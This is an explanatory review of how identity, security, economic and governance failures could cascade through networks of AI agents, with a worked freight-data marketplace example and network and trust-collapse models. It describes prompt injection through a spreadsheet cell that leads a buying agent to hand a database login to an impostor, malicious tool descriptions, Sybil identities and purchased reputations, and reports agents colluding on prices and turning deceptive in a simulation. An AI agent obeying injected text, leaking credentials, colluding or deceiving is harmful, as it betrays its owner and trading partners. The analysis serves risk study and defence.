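# Coupled systemic risks in networks of autonomous AI agents

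## The four kinds of failure and how each could cause the others

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, such as looking things up, running other software, writing messages and sometimes spending money. An agent network is a set of AI agents, often with different owners, that exchange messages, delegate tasks or pay one another. The idea is older than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one program announced a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awarded the job. But a single organisation normally ran all the programs in such a system and could vouch for them. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that participants in an open network can no longer count on a common identity provider, authorisation policy, audit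 mechanism, reputation system or way of settling payments.

Failures in these networks can concern identity, economic viability, security or governance. A marketplace may survive any one of them for a while, but one failure could cause another. A fraudulent account could drive honest sellers out of business, or an operator's bankruptcy could leave a registry unguarded. Systemic risk is the risk that a local failure disables a large part of a network. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term to finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system. The paper uses it only for harm to a large part of society. That definition is narrower than the one used here, because a data marketplace could collapse entirely and few people outside it would notice.

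### One purchase and the software behind it

Suppose a furniture importer has an agent that buys market data. The importer asks it for this week's container freight rates and lets it spend five dollars. On an online marketplace, the agent finds and hires a seller that a fraudster set up that morning under the name of a well-known data firm.

To search the marketplace, the buyer's agent needs to operate outside software, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives it a standard way to do so. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The language model reads the list and picks a tool. The agent's software then sends the request to the server and adds the response to the text that the model reads next. This last step is a weak point because, as Zhu and colleagues explain,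 a language model processes its owner's instructions and outside material in the same stream of text, so it may mistake a sentence in a downloaded file for an instruction. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this confusion prompt injection. The tool list can also carry such an attack. In ToolHijacker, which the survey describes, malicious tool descriptions steer an agent towards tools that the attacker controls.

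Agents communicate with each other through a different protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. The seller publishes an "agent card", a small file with its name, skills, web address and login method. The buyer's agent fetches the card and sends a message that opens a task. The seller's agent returns progress reports and then the result. A fraudster can put any name on a card. A digital signature can prove that the holder of a particular key wrote the card, but the buyer still needs independent evidence that the key belongs to the data firm.

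ERC-8004, also written EIP-8004, is a standard for public registries of agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. An identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its description and addresses. A reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and a validation registry holds the results of checks on an agent's work. Registration needs nobody's approval. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, counts this openness as a virtue of blockchains in general, since anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can have an identity at once and even issue credentials about itself. For the importer, though, an entry in the registry proves little more than control of a key. The token can also change hands, and the feedback stays with it, so a fraudster could buy a token that already has a good reputation.

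The buyer's agent pays through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025 and named after the web status code 402, "payment required". When the agent requests the file, the seller's server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment, usually in a dollar-backed digital currency, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server, or a payment service acting for it, checks the payment and releases the file. Cards are poorly suited to such small payments. Xu puts the typical card processor's minimum fee at $0.30 plus a percentage, while a single query to an AI model might cost $0.001. However, unlike a card payment, which a bank can reverse if it is disputed, a settled blockchain transfer generally stays with the recipient.

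The importer's agent pays three dollars and receives a spreadsheet of plausible but invented rates. A cell near the bottom contains a request for the login to the importer's order database, "to tailor next week's figures", and the agent sends it.

### Telling the four failures apart

The purchase began with an identity failure, in which participants cannot tell which agent they are dealing with, who controls it or what it is authorised to do. These questions are separate, since even if the seller had belonged to the data firm, it might still have lacked permission to sell that file. Deceivers often use Sybil identities, which are many apparently separate identities controlled by one party. If two hundred of them had each left a positive review in the reputation registry, the impostor would have looked established.

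The leaked login led to a security failure, in which an attacker, or an agent exceeding its authority, gains access to or control over agents, credentials, data or money. An economic failure occurs when agents, services or the network don't earn enough to cover computing, fees, security and losses. A season's shipping contracts at the wrong price might ruin an importer, even though three dollars would not. The data firm may also decide that a marketplace full of its impersonators is not worth the fees. Shortfalls can also arise without fraud. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes agents whose open-ended exchanges with one another run up computing bills far out of proportion to the work.

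Governance failure means that nobody is able, obliged or motivated to set rules, detect violations, stop harm or assign liability. In the marketplace, the ability, duty and motivation to act may well belong to different people. The operator can remove the impostor but perhaps has no duty to. A regulator has the duty but sees none of the traffic, and the importer is highly motivated but can do nothing. Xu observes that an agent faces no meaningful consequence for breach of contract beyond termination. Any claim therefore has to be made against a person or company behind the agent.

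One failure can cause another only if they are two events that could have happened separately, such as the false name on the marketplace and the fraudster's later intrusion into the order database. The intrusion is a security failure, and one could also call it an identity failure because he logged in as the importer, but these are two descriptions of one event, so neither caused the other.

### Twelve possible links

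Two kinds of failure are coupled when one makes the other more likely or more severe. Each of the four kinds could affect the other three, which gives twelve directed links. For each link, the table lists one mechanism in the freight-data marketplace and an observation that would be evidence for or against it.

| Link | How it could happen | What one would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity → security | The buyer's agent takes the impostor for the data firm and gives it a database login. | Break-ins at buyers who met impostors and at similar buyers who did not |
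| Identity → economics | Buyers cannot tell honest sellers from false ones and offer everyone less; honest sellers leave. | Prices and seller departures after a wave of impostors |
| Identity → governance | The operator bans an account but cannot find its owner, so nobody is liable. | Complaints that end without a responsible party |
| Security → identity | A thief copies the genuine seller's signing key and makes offers in its name. | False offers under stolen keys |
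| Security → economics | Theft, refunds and repairs cost a seller more than it earns. | Sales and costs at breached and unbreached sellers |
| Security → governance | An intruder deletes the logs that the operator needs to settle disputes. | Disputes that stall for lack of records |
| Economics → identity | The marketplace pays a bonus for each new account, and one person opens hundreds. | Accounts per controller before and after the bonus |
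| Economics → security | Revenue falls and the seller cancels its security monitoring. | Security spending, then break-ins, after a loss of revenue |
| Economics → governance | The operator lives on one large seller's fees and does not dare suspend it. | Penalties for large and small sellers for the same offence |
| Governance → identity | Nobody has a duty to check registrations, so the impostor's entry stays up. | Impostors in registries with and without checks |
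| Governance → security | No rule makes victims report a breach, so the same trick works on the next buyer. | Repeat attacks with and without a reporting rule |
| Governance → economics | Nobody knows who pays for an agent's mistakes, so firms keep their agents at home. | Trade before and after a clear rule on liability |

Several of these links can work in more than one way. For instance, economic pressures can weaken security even if nobody's revenue falls. Ruan describes a form of adverse selection in which careful agents lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. If an honest seller takes four seconds to verify a buyer and charges a few cents more for it, a purchasing agent that ranks offers by price and speed will choose another seller. The market's average level of security can then decline even as the market grows.

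Economic harm from an identity failure can spread far without any further attack. Zhu and colleagues note that one agent's output may become another agent's instruction, evidence, memory, tool input or basis for payment. The importer's agent might resell a summary of the false freight rates to a retailer's agent, which then uses it to set prices. Xu proposes an automatic contract that holds the buyer's money until the seller proves that it has done the job. This is a safeguard for some jobs, because a machine can verify that a calculation ran correctly, but it has no comparable way to verify that a shipping line charged a certain price last Tuesday. Zhu and colleagues favour blockchains but concede that the technology cannot establish whether retrieved information is true.

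Each kind of failure might also make another less likely. A break-in might frighten the operator into hiring security staff. A wave of impostors might lead to identity checks that the sellers had resisted for years, and a marketplace with little money passing through it is less attractive to thieves. A plausible mechanism therefore isn't enough to show whether one failure makes another more or less likely, let alone by how much.

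### Coupling, common cause and coincidence

Two failures that occur together may be unrelated. If a marketplace has an impostor scandal in one week out of ten and, independently, a payment outage just as often, both will fall in the same week about once in a hundred weeks, or roughly every two years. Among fifty such marketplaces, this will happen about once every two weeks, so anyone who collects striking cases will find plenty.

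Common cause is harder to rule out. It means that one fault, such as a flaw in a shared AI model, produces several failures without any of them causing the others. If two thousand importers have agents that use the same language model, a sentence in the spreadsheet that fools one agent will probably fool most of them, and the fraudster can send the file to them all in an afternoon. The damage would look like an epidemic, even though no agent had passed anything to another. In contagion, one agent passes a compromise or unsafe behaviour to another through their interaction. This would happen if the importer's agent, once compromised, forwarded the poisoned file to its business partners.

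*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the best-known survey of the subject, lists both possibilities under the heading of network effects, as "error propagation" and "homogeneity and correlated failures". They need different remedies, however. Cutting the connections between agents stops contagion but doesn't fix a shared flaw, which requires repairing the model or using several different ones. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can run the agents once connected and once in isolation, with the same outside inputs. If just as many fail in isolation, their interaction wasn't the cause. Real incidents can combine the two, as when a shared flaw lets an attacker in at many points and contagion spreads the failure further.

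### What would establish a link, a chain and a loop

A link is one failure causing another. Evidence for it has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the notation of causal inference, failure A makes failure B more likely if

P(B | do(A)) > P(B | do(not A)),

where "do" means that somebody brings A about, or prevents it, and leaves everything else alone. An experimenter can simply decide at random which buyers' agents meet an impostor and count the break-ins afterwards. Outside the laboratory a sudden change can sometimes stand in for the coin toss, such as a marketplace that introduces identity checks in one country first. Logs help as well, because they can show the stolen login in use. Correlation alone is weak evidence, since careless firms are likely to be bad both at checking sellers and at protecting databases.

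A chain is several links in sequence, such as an identity failure that causes a security failure, which causes an economic one. Proving each link separately does not quite prove the chain, because the break-ins that impostors cause may be small, and those that bankrupt sellers may be of a different kind. A better test would follow the whole sequence in the same population and then block the middle step. If the marketplace prevents the break-ins but lets the impostors carry on, the sellers' losses should shrink. If they don't, the harm reached the sellers by some other path.

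A loop is a chain of failures that returns to the first failure and worsens it. Suppose that a 10 per cent rise in impostors causes an 8 per cent fall in revenue, that a 10 per cent fall in revenue causes 8 per cent more break-ins, and that 10 per cent more break-ins cause 8 per cent more impostors, through stolen keys. An initial 10 per cent rise in impostors then causes a further rise of 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5.1 per cent. The next circuit adds about 2.6 per cent, and so on. If g is the share of the rise that returns after each circuit, the total is the initial rise divided by 1 − g, in this case about 20.5 per cent. These three strong links therefore roughly double the initial rise, which then levels off. If each figure of 8 were 11, each circuit would add more than the one before, and the growth would continue until a factor outside this calculation stopped it, perhaps because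 no honest sellers remained.

A researcher who claims that different kinds of failure form a loop has to show that the last failure leads to more of the first. A fraud that leads to a break-in and then a bankruptcy is a chain, and it becomes a loop only if the bankruptcy leads to more fraud than there would have been without it. The observations must run long enough to detect that increase. Falling prices that prompt sales, which push prices down further, are also a feedback loop, but they involve only one kind of failure and so are not evidence of coupling between different kinds.

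Contagion can be measured by the reproduction number, R, which is borrowed from epidemiology. Here it is the average number of agents to which one affected agent spreads the failure. In the simplest case R = c × p, where c is the number of agents that a compromised agent contacts before somebody removes it and p is the chance that each contact succeeds. With 12 contacts and a 5 per cent chance, R is 0.6, and one compromised agent leads on average to an outbreak of 2.5 agents, including itself, before the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, an outbreak can grow, but the first few transmissions may fail by chance, and growth slows as the attack runs out of agents it has not reached. The average can also be misleading in a network where most agents talk to three others and a few talk to thousands.

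R describes the spread of one kind of failure among agents, so a large R alone is not a sign of coupling. But coupling may affect R. If the marketplace has nobody on duty to remove compromised agents and they stay active for twice as long, 12 contacts become 24 and R rises from 0.6 to 1.2. A governance failure would then have turned a contained security failure into one that can spread.

### Proposed mechanisms and expert ratings

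Most of the twelve links have a precedent in the literature, though no single work argues for all of them. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude, as two data sellers would if their agents kept freight prices high together. Seven risk factors cut across these failures, including commitment and trust, destabilising dynamics and multi-agent security. Hammond and colleagues give cascading security failures and feedback loops as instances of these factors, and list the diffusion of accountability among the ethical consequences. The report covers much of what is in the table, but it is a catalogue of risks, and its headings do not show how much a failure of trust adds to the chance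 of a break-in. It also notes that the factors are not necessarily exhaustive or mutually exclusive.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on the economic side. It examines how "permeable" a market of agents is, meaning how far events inside it can affect the human economy and the reverse. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for humans to supervise in real time. No single participant controls permeability, so anyone who wants a barrier has to get many others to agree to it. Governance failure can therefore cause economic failure, because a crisis among agents can spread to the human economy when no one can impose a barrier.

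Their warning example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour while trading algorithms reacted to one another. It shows that automated markets can fail faster than people can respond. It is less helpful as evidence that one kind of failure can cause another, since the spiral ran from prices to trades and back. US regulators had detailed trading records but still needed almost five months to publish their explanation. A failure in an agent network with no common logs would be much harder to reconstruct.

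Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, use imagined scenarios. In an electricity grid, trading agents follow one another and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In a welfare system, agents end up scoring citizens although nobody designed them to. Such scenarios are good for finding risks that no one has thought of. They show that a chain of events is coherent, but a scenario in which a frightened operator tightens the rules, with beneficial effects, can be equally coherent.

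Ruan comes closest to covering the four kinds of failure. Four of the paper's six "bottlenecks" are porous security (which includes faked identities), opaque governance, unsustainable running costs and cascading failures. In a simulated agent economy called La Serenissima, 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises, which Ruan attributes to the absence of institutions that would have punished the gaming of reputations. Supporting that attribution would require a comparison with the same economy with enforcement switched on. Ruan also has a stake in the paper's proposed remedy, a platform and token that Ruan's NetX Foundation is behind.

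Expert opinion offers a different kind of support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. One was "multi-agent risks", defined as risks from the incentives of interacting agents or from the structure of the systems they form, including cascading failures, new security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. Experts rated severity only in fields they claimed to know, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

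Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as now, the panel did not rank multi-agent risks among the five most severe. The fifth risk averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so multi-agent risks scored no higher than that. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards instead, the panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so their estimated chance was between 5 and 10 per cent. That puts them around the middle of the list, though such a probability would be alarming in dam safety or aviation.

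It is hard to know how far to trust the number. Saeri and colleagues say their averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

A more basic difficulty for the question of coupling is that the experts on the panel judged each risk separately. A results page by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose members helped lead the study, gives the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk. Governance failure, security vulnerabilities and fraud each had a separate entry, and nobody had to say how much more likely a security breach becomes once governance has failed. The study did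 not assess joint probabilities, though Saeri and colleagues think that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, and they acknowledge that their categories put distinct labels on risks that interact.

They do suggest one such interaction. Competition may tempt AI developers to press for weaker regulation, which would link economics to governance across an industry. One of the panel's experts objected to the category itself, calling multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If that is right, the panel counted some of the harm from agent networks under fraud, cyberattacks or governance failure, and its separate score for multi-agent risks is too low. A later panel could test the idea by rating the chance of a serious breach twice, once for a marketplace that verifies its sellers and once for a marketplace that does not. The difference would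 measure how much experts think verification affects the chance of a breach.

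## Models of dependent networks and collapsing trust

Experts who rate risks one at a time don't estimate how strongly one failure depends on another. A mathematical model represents that dependence as a number, so researchers can vary it and calculate the effect on the rest of the system. The models relevant to agent networks come from physics, economics and computer science, and several are older than today's agents. They are useful for identifying which arrangements could collapse suddenly, but little help in predicting when a particular marketplace will, because nobody has measured most of the numbers they need.

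### Two networks that need each other

The standard model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010. Their example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it. The power stations need the communication servers for control, and the servers need the stations for electricity. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, illustrate this with a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout on 28 September 2003. One failed station switches off four servers, three more servers lose contact with the rest of their network, and the stations connected to them shut down in turn, until more than half of the system is out. The simulation pairs each server with the nearest power station, so it demonstrates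 the mechanism but does not reconstruct the actual blackout.

An agent marketplace might have a similar structure. Suppose each agent exchanges messages with some partners and has payment arrangements with others, and needs both to trade. It then has one node in a message network and another in a payment network. In the model, the links within each network are random, with an average of k per node. Every node has one counterpart in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails when it is cut off from the largest cluster in its own network, called the giant component.

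Now remove some agents at random and let p be the share that survives. Let P be the share that still belongs to the main cluster once the failures stop. In a single network, an agent belongs to that cluster if it survived and has at least one link into it. It has kP such links on average, and with random linking the chance of having none is exp(−kP). Therefore

P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

With two fully dependent networks, an agent needs a link into the main cluster in both. Because the two sets of links are independent, the chance is squared:

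P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

A single network keeps a main cluster as long as p is above 1/k, while a dependent pair keeps one only if p is above about 2.455/k. With five links per agent (k = 5), the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.49. Solving the two equations for this case gives the following shares of the original agents.

| Agents lost at random | Still connected, one network | Still connected, two dependent networks |
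|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 77% |
| 40% | 56% | 51% |
| 50% | 45% | 31% |
| 52% | 42% | 0% |
| 60% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

Dependence between the two networks makes little difference for losses of up to 40 per cent. As the loss rises from 50 to 52 per cent, the pair goes from keeping almost a third of its agents to keeping none, whereas the single network shrinks gradually to nothing as losses increase. In a marketplace with a few hundred agents, the threshold would be less sharp, and the same loss would destroy the pair only some of the time.

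In the cascade behind the 60 per cent row, 40 per cent of agents survive the initial loss, but only 31.9 per cent of the original agents are still connected to the main cluster of the message network. The payment links among these agents keep only 20.4 per cent connected, and the extra losses shrink the message network's main cluster to 10.2 per cent. The payment network is then in the same position as if it had lost 84 per cent of its agents at random. With five links per agent, it can survive a random loss of at most 80 per cent, so it falls apart and the message network collapses too.

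All the extra damage comes from differences between the two sets of links. If every agent paid exactly the agents it talked to, the same agents would lose contact in both networks, and the two would behave like a single network. Buyers presumably do pay many of the agents they talk to, so the squared formula probably overstates the danger for this kind of marketplace.

Near the threshold, a collapse may give little warning. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes a plateau on which the main cluster shrinks very slowly for many steps before it suddenly disintegrates. According to the review, a small intervention during the plateau could stop the cascade. An operator would first have to recognize the small, steady losses as a cascade.

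### Backups, loops and hubs

Real networks are rarely so dependent. Some servers have emergency generators, and some agents have a second way to pay. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. Again with k = 5, a fully dependent pair would collapse if the message network lost 60 per cent of its agents. If only half of the agents in each network depend on the other, then according to their equations 31 per cent of the message network's agents stay connected after the same loss, nearly as many as if it stood alone, and the payment network keeps 63 per cent.

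Weakening the dependence can also make the collapse gradual instead of sudden. This happens once fewer than about 21 per cent of the message network's agents depend on payments, even if every agent in the payment network still depends on the message network. Failures still pass back and forth between the two. At that threshold, with k = 5, the pair can survive a random loss of about 63 per cent instead of 51. Beyond that loss, the payment network gradually breaks down while about 16 per cent of the message network's agents are still connected. An operator could therefore gain a lot by giving many agents, but not all, a backup.

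This reassuring result depends on random links. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines lattices, in which each node links only to its immediate neighbours, as on a chessboard, and finds that any dependence between two lattices, however slight, makes the collapse abrupt. Agents have no fixed place on a map, but a marketplace where each agent deals only with a few others in the same region and trade might resemble a lattice more than a random network.

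*Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) extended the model to any number n of networks by replacing the square with the power n. With k = 5, four fully dependent networks would collapse after a random loss of about 30 per cent. The formula would apply to four services that every agent needs, such as messaging, payment, login and data storage. Identity, economics, security and governance do not fit it because they are kinds of failure, not sets of linked nodes.

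Gao and colleagues also considered dependencies that form a loop. Suppose that each seller needs a payment service, each payment service needs a registry, and each registry needs a seller. If the path from a seller always leads back to the same seller, the loop changes nothing. If it leads to a random other seller, one failure causes the next around a long cycle. Gao and colleagues show that the failure of about ln N nodes is then enough to bring down almost all N. For a million sellers, ln N is about 14. The result is so extreme because no node has a backup and no failure is partial, but it shows that where a loop leads can greatly affect how far failures spread.

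Most real networks have less evenly spread links than the random ones in these calculations, and in many, a few hubs have far more links than the other nodes. A single network with hubs withstands random losses particularly well because most of the losses hit nodes with few links. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that when two networks depend on each other, the more uneven the links, the smaller the random loss that destroys both. A hub in one network may depend on a node with few links in the other and fail when that node fails.

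This matters because AI agents seem to form hubs. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) compares several platforms and reports that group interactions among agents degrade into star patterns around a dominant participant. The paper argues that such patterns suppress sudden collective shifts in behaviour. This does not contradict the result on dependent pairs, because that result is about services that need one another, while the paper's argument is about behaviour that spreads from agent to agent.

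Reputation tends to concentrate as well. *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (Pavlovic, 2008) shows that when buyers return to sellers they already trust, a few sellers become highly trusted hubs. Random failures do little harm to such a system, but attacks aimed at the hubs can do a lot. Pavlovic assumes that the longer a seller has been honest, the less likely it is to cheat. If a fraudster can buy an identity along with its good reviews, as the ERC-8004 registry allows, this assumption fails for the identities most worth buying.

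Dependence can also grow without anyone planning it. De Domenico and Baronchelli (2019), in *The fragility of decentralised trustless socio-technical systems*, attribute the 21 June 2017 flash crash on the Ethereum blockchain platform to people's coordinated behaviour, which set off a cascade across several connected systems. When one system becomes critical to all the others in this way, they call this "emergent centralisation".

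*Multilayer network science* (2025), a review, reports that experiments with coupled layers of superconducting material confirmed the abrupt transition predicted by the theory of dependent networks. This is good evidence for the theory where its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence that they hold for agents. An abrupt collapse of a marketplace would not prove that two networks had brought each other down, because a single network can collapse just as abruptly in models described by Valdez and colleagues, where the work of a failed node shifts to the remaining nodes and overloads them.

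### How trust can collapse without a large shock

In the models so far, a node either works or has failed permanently, whereas trust comes in degrees and can return. *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet, 2014) presents a model of trust prompted by the 2008 financial crisis. On 10 October 2008, the gap between the interest rate on loans between banks and the rate on US government debt reached 4.57 percentage points, compared with a long-term average of 0.30. Workers and factories were still as productive as they had been a few weeks before.

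The participants in the model could be banks, firms or people. Each has a level of perceived trustworthiness, h, which is the sum of three terms:

h = h₀ + f·h\*·k·tanh(m/h\*) + d·min(0, δh).

The term h₀ stands for the participant's own qualities. The middle term is the trust it gains from its k partners, whose average trustworthiness is m. The constant f sets the size of this effect, and the tanh function with the constant h\* limits how much each partner can contribute. In the last term, which counts only falls in trustworthiness, δh is the latest change and d is the "panic factor". A respected firm that is rapidly losing partners therefore looks worse than its current trustworthiness would suggest, which gives its remaining partners a reason to leave too.

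Relationships in turn depend on trust. Every so often a pair of participants reconsiders its relationship and ends it with probability 1/(1 + z), where z = exp(αH − βD). H is the average trustworthiness in the whole network, and D is the difference in trustworthiness between the two partners. A larger D makes a break more likely because participants prefer others like themselves. With α = 1 and two equally trustworthy partners, the chance of a break is under 5 per cent when H is 3, 50 per cent when H is 0 and 95 per cent when H is −3. New relationships also form more easily when H is high.

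One broken relationship therefore lowers the trustworthiness of both former partners and, slightly, the average. This makes other relationships more likely to break, and the panic term makes a rapid loss more damaging than a slow one. The same feedback works in reverse when trust is growing, so for many values of the constants the network has two stable states, one with many relationships and high trust and one with few relationships and low trust.

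Because these states coexist, the network can collapse without a large shock. In a simulation of 100 participants with a high panic factor, the network kept switching between them without any outside event. A few relationships broke by chance, others followed, and the network fell apart quickly, then recovered slowly and steadily. In much larger networks, such chance collapses are extremely rare, but a slow change in conditions can cause a collapse instead. When da Gama Batista and colleagues gradually lowered the participants' intrinsic trustworthiness, the dense network broke up at about −1 on their scale. When they raised it again, the network did not recover until about 0, so between those values its state depended on its history.

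A buyer's software might drop a seller within seconds of a bad review, which suggests a high panic factor, but it might also ignore rumours that would alarm a banker. The model also leaves out attackers and security budgets. Its feedback runs only between trust and relationships, so by itself it gives no reason to think that a collapse of trust would cause a breach.

### Trust that rests on other trust

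Trust in one property of an agent often presupposes trust in another. An excellent delivery record is worth little if the buyer isn't sure that the record belongs to the seller. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, express this in a formula for trust with several layers. If T_ℓ is the trust in layer ℓ on its own evidence, the trust that remains usable is

T̃_ℓ = T_ℓ × ∏_(k<ℓ) (1 − C_ℓk(1 − T_k)).

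The product runs over all lower layers k. C_ℓk is the degree to which layer ℓ depends on layer k, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the importer's agent rates a seller's delivery record at 0.9, and this rating depends on the seller's identity to a degree of 0.8. If trust in the identity falls from 1 to 0.2, the usable trust in the record falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.32, even though the seller has not missed a delivery.

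This is a rule for calculating trust, not a finding about how trust behaves. It also works in only one direction. A failure in a lower layer reduces trust in the layers above it, but a bad delivery record never reduces trust in the identity. The formula can therefore represent a chain of failures but not a loop.

### A loop from breach to security budget

For a loop to form, the effects of a breach must in turn weaken security, which they could do by reducing revenue. Suppose a breach frightens buyers away from the freight-data marketplace. The marketplace then earns less in fees and spends less on security, so more breaches follow. The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how such a loop would behave.

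Let T be trust, measured as the share of potential buyers who are willing to use the marketplace. Transactions are proportional to T, and a fixed share of the fees pays for security, so the security budget is proportional to T too. Each week a tenth of the missing trust comes back, while breaches drive away a share exp(−4.7T) of the buyers who still trust the marketplace. That share shrinks as the security budget grows. Trust in the following week, T', is then

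T' = T + 0.1(1 − T) − T·exp(−4.7T).

Trust stays constant where the weekly gain equals the loss, which happens near 0.84, 0.43 and 0.22. The values near 0.84 and 0.22 are stable, because trust returns to them after a small disturbance. The value near 0.43 is a tipping point between them. If a breach cuts trust from 0.84 to 0.50, the marketplace regains 0.050 in the next week and loses 0.048, so trust eventually returns to 0.84. If trust falls to 0.40, the marketplace regains 0.060 but loses 0.061, and trust sinks to 0.22.

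These changes are small, so trust takes about 46 weeks to fall from 0.40 to 0.30 and about 92 weeks to climb from 0.50 to 0.80. Anyone who watched the marketplace for only a month after the breach would have trouble telling the recovery from the collapse.

If the security budget instead stays at its level before the breach, the loss term becomes T·exp(−4.7 × 0.84), or about 0.02T, and trust stays constant only at 0.84. From 0.40, trust rises to 0.45 within a week and reaches 0.80 in about 20 weeks. The link from revenue to security therefore produced the low state, and cutting that link is the kind of test that could distinguish a loop from a chain. In this example, a reserve equal to a little over four weeks of normal security spending would cover the whole funding shortfall while trust recovers.

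However, the example has two stable states only if the coefficient for how effectively money prevents breaches, set here to 4.7, is between about 4.5 and 4.85. At 5, trust recovers from any fall, and at 4.4 it sinks to about 0.18 even without a spectacular breach. A loop from breaches to budgets can therefore exist without a tipping point, so evidence that each link in the loop is real would not show that the marketplace is in danger of collapse.

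Economists have studied a similar loop in Bitcoin, which pays the owners of the computers that guard its ledger in newly created bitcoins. In the model in *Decentralizing Money* (Pagnotta, 2021), if people expect a low price, these owners invest less, which makes an attack easier. Users then want fewer bitcoins, which keeps the price low. Expecting a high price can keep the price high in the same way. The same technology can therefore lead to several combinations of price and security, but only one outcome remains when Pagnotta leaves out security concerns.

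*A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) adds that a higher price, which normally stabilises the market by discouraging buyers, also attracts them by paying for security. If the second effect is too strong, several outcomes become possible, along with the "death spirals" that the paper associates with cryptocurrency markets. It proposes to test the theory on Bitcoin's "halvings", which are scheduled cuts in the reward for guarding the ledger.

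The parallel with agent marketplaces is incomplete. Agents that use x402 usually pay in a dollar-backed currency, and distrust of one marketplace should not lower that currency's price. The marketplace's fee income can still fall, but its managers choose how much of it to spend on security, whereas Bitcoin's security spending is largely set automatically by its rules.

Those managers might well spend more after a breach. *Beyond Hurwicz* (2026) treats trust and security as substitutes. When participants are willing to refrain from cheating, extra enforcement prevents little, so the best level of security falls as trust rises. In this model, a loss of trust calls for more security, which dampens the original problem. But a breach can also leave a marketplace with less money to buy protection, so whether the feedback dampens or amplifies the problem depends on which effect is larger. Even a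 solvent operator may spend too little if much of the damage falls on others.

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model public trust in government AI and the controversies that affect it as a feedback loop without a tipping point. Their equations are linear, so the size of a shock does not determine whether it fades. Every shock fades if the combined feedback is weak enough, and even a small one generally grows if the feedback is too strong. This condition generalises to many variables the rule that an effect dies out when each pass around a loop returns less than all of it. Lai and colleagues conclude that a system with high trust can be unstable and one with low trust stable. They have not calibrated the model to data, and they describe one of its assumptions, that higher trust intensifies controversies by drawing attention to them, as a modelling choice.

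### How insecurity raises an agent's costs

Fear is not the only way in which a security problem can hurt a marketplace, because protection and losses both cost money. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, build these costs into an account of what it takes to run an agent. Their tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes and its provider bills for, not the tokens on a blockchain. The total cost is

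C_total = C_compute + C_coord + C_defense + E[L_attack].

The total cost is the sum of the costs of computing, coordination with other agents and defence, plus the expected loss from attacks. Defence includes filters, checks on where information came from and restricted environments in which an agent can do little damage. More defence raises costs immediately but reduces the expected loss, so the best amount minimises the total.

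Suppose that a purchase costs the importer's agent 2 cents in computing and 1 cent in coordination, and that one purchase in 1,000 leads to an attack that costs $200. The expected loss per purchase is 20 cents, which brings the total cost to 23 cents. A filter that costs 3 cents per purchase and stops nine attacks out of ten reduces the expected loss to 2 cents and the total to 8 cents. A second filter at the same price isn't worth buying, since it could save at most 2 cents. Most of the cost of an undefended purchase comes from insecurity, and insecurity costs the agent's owner money even if no attack succeeds, because the owner pays for the defence on every purchase.

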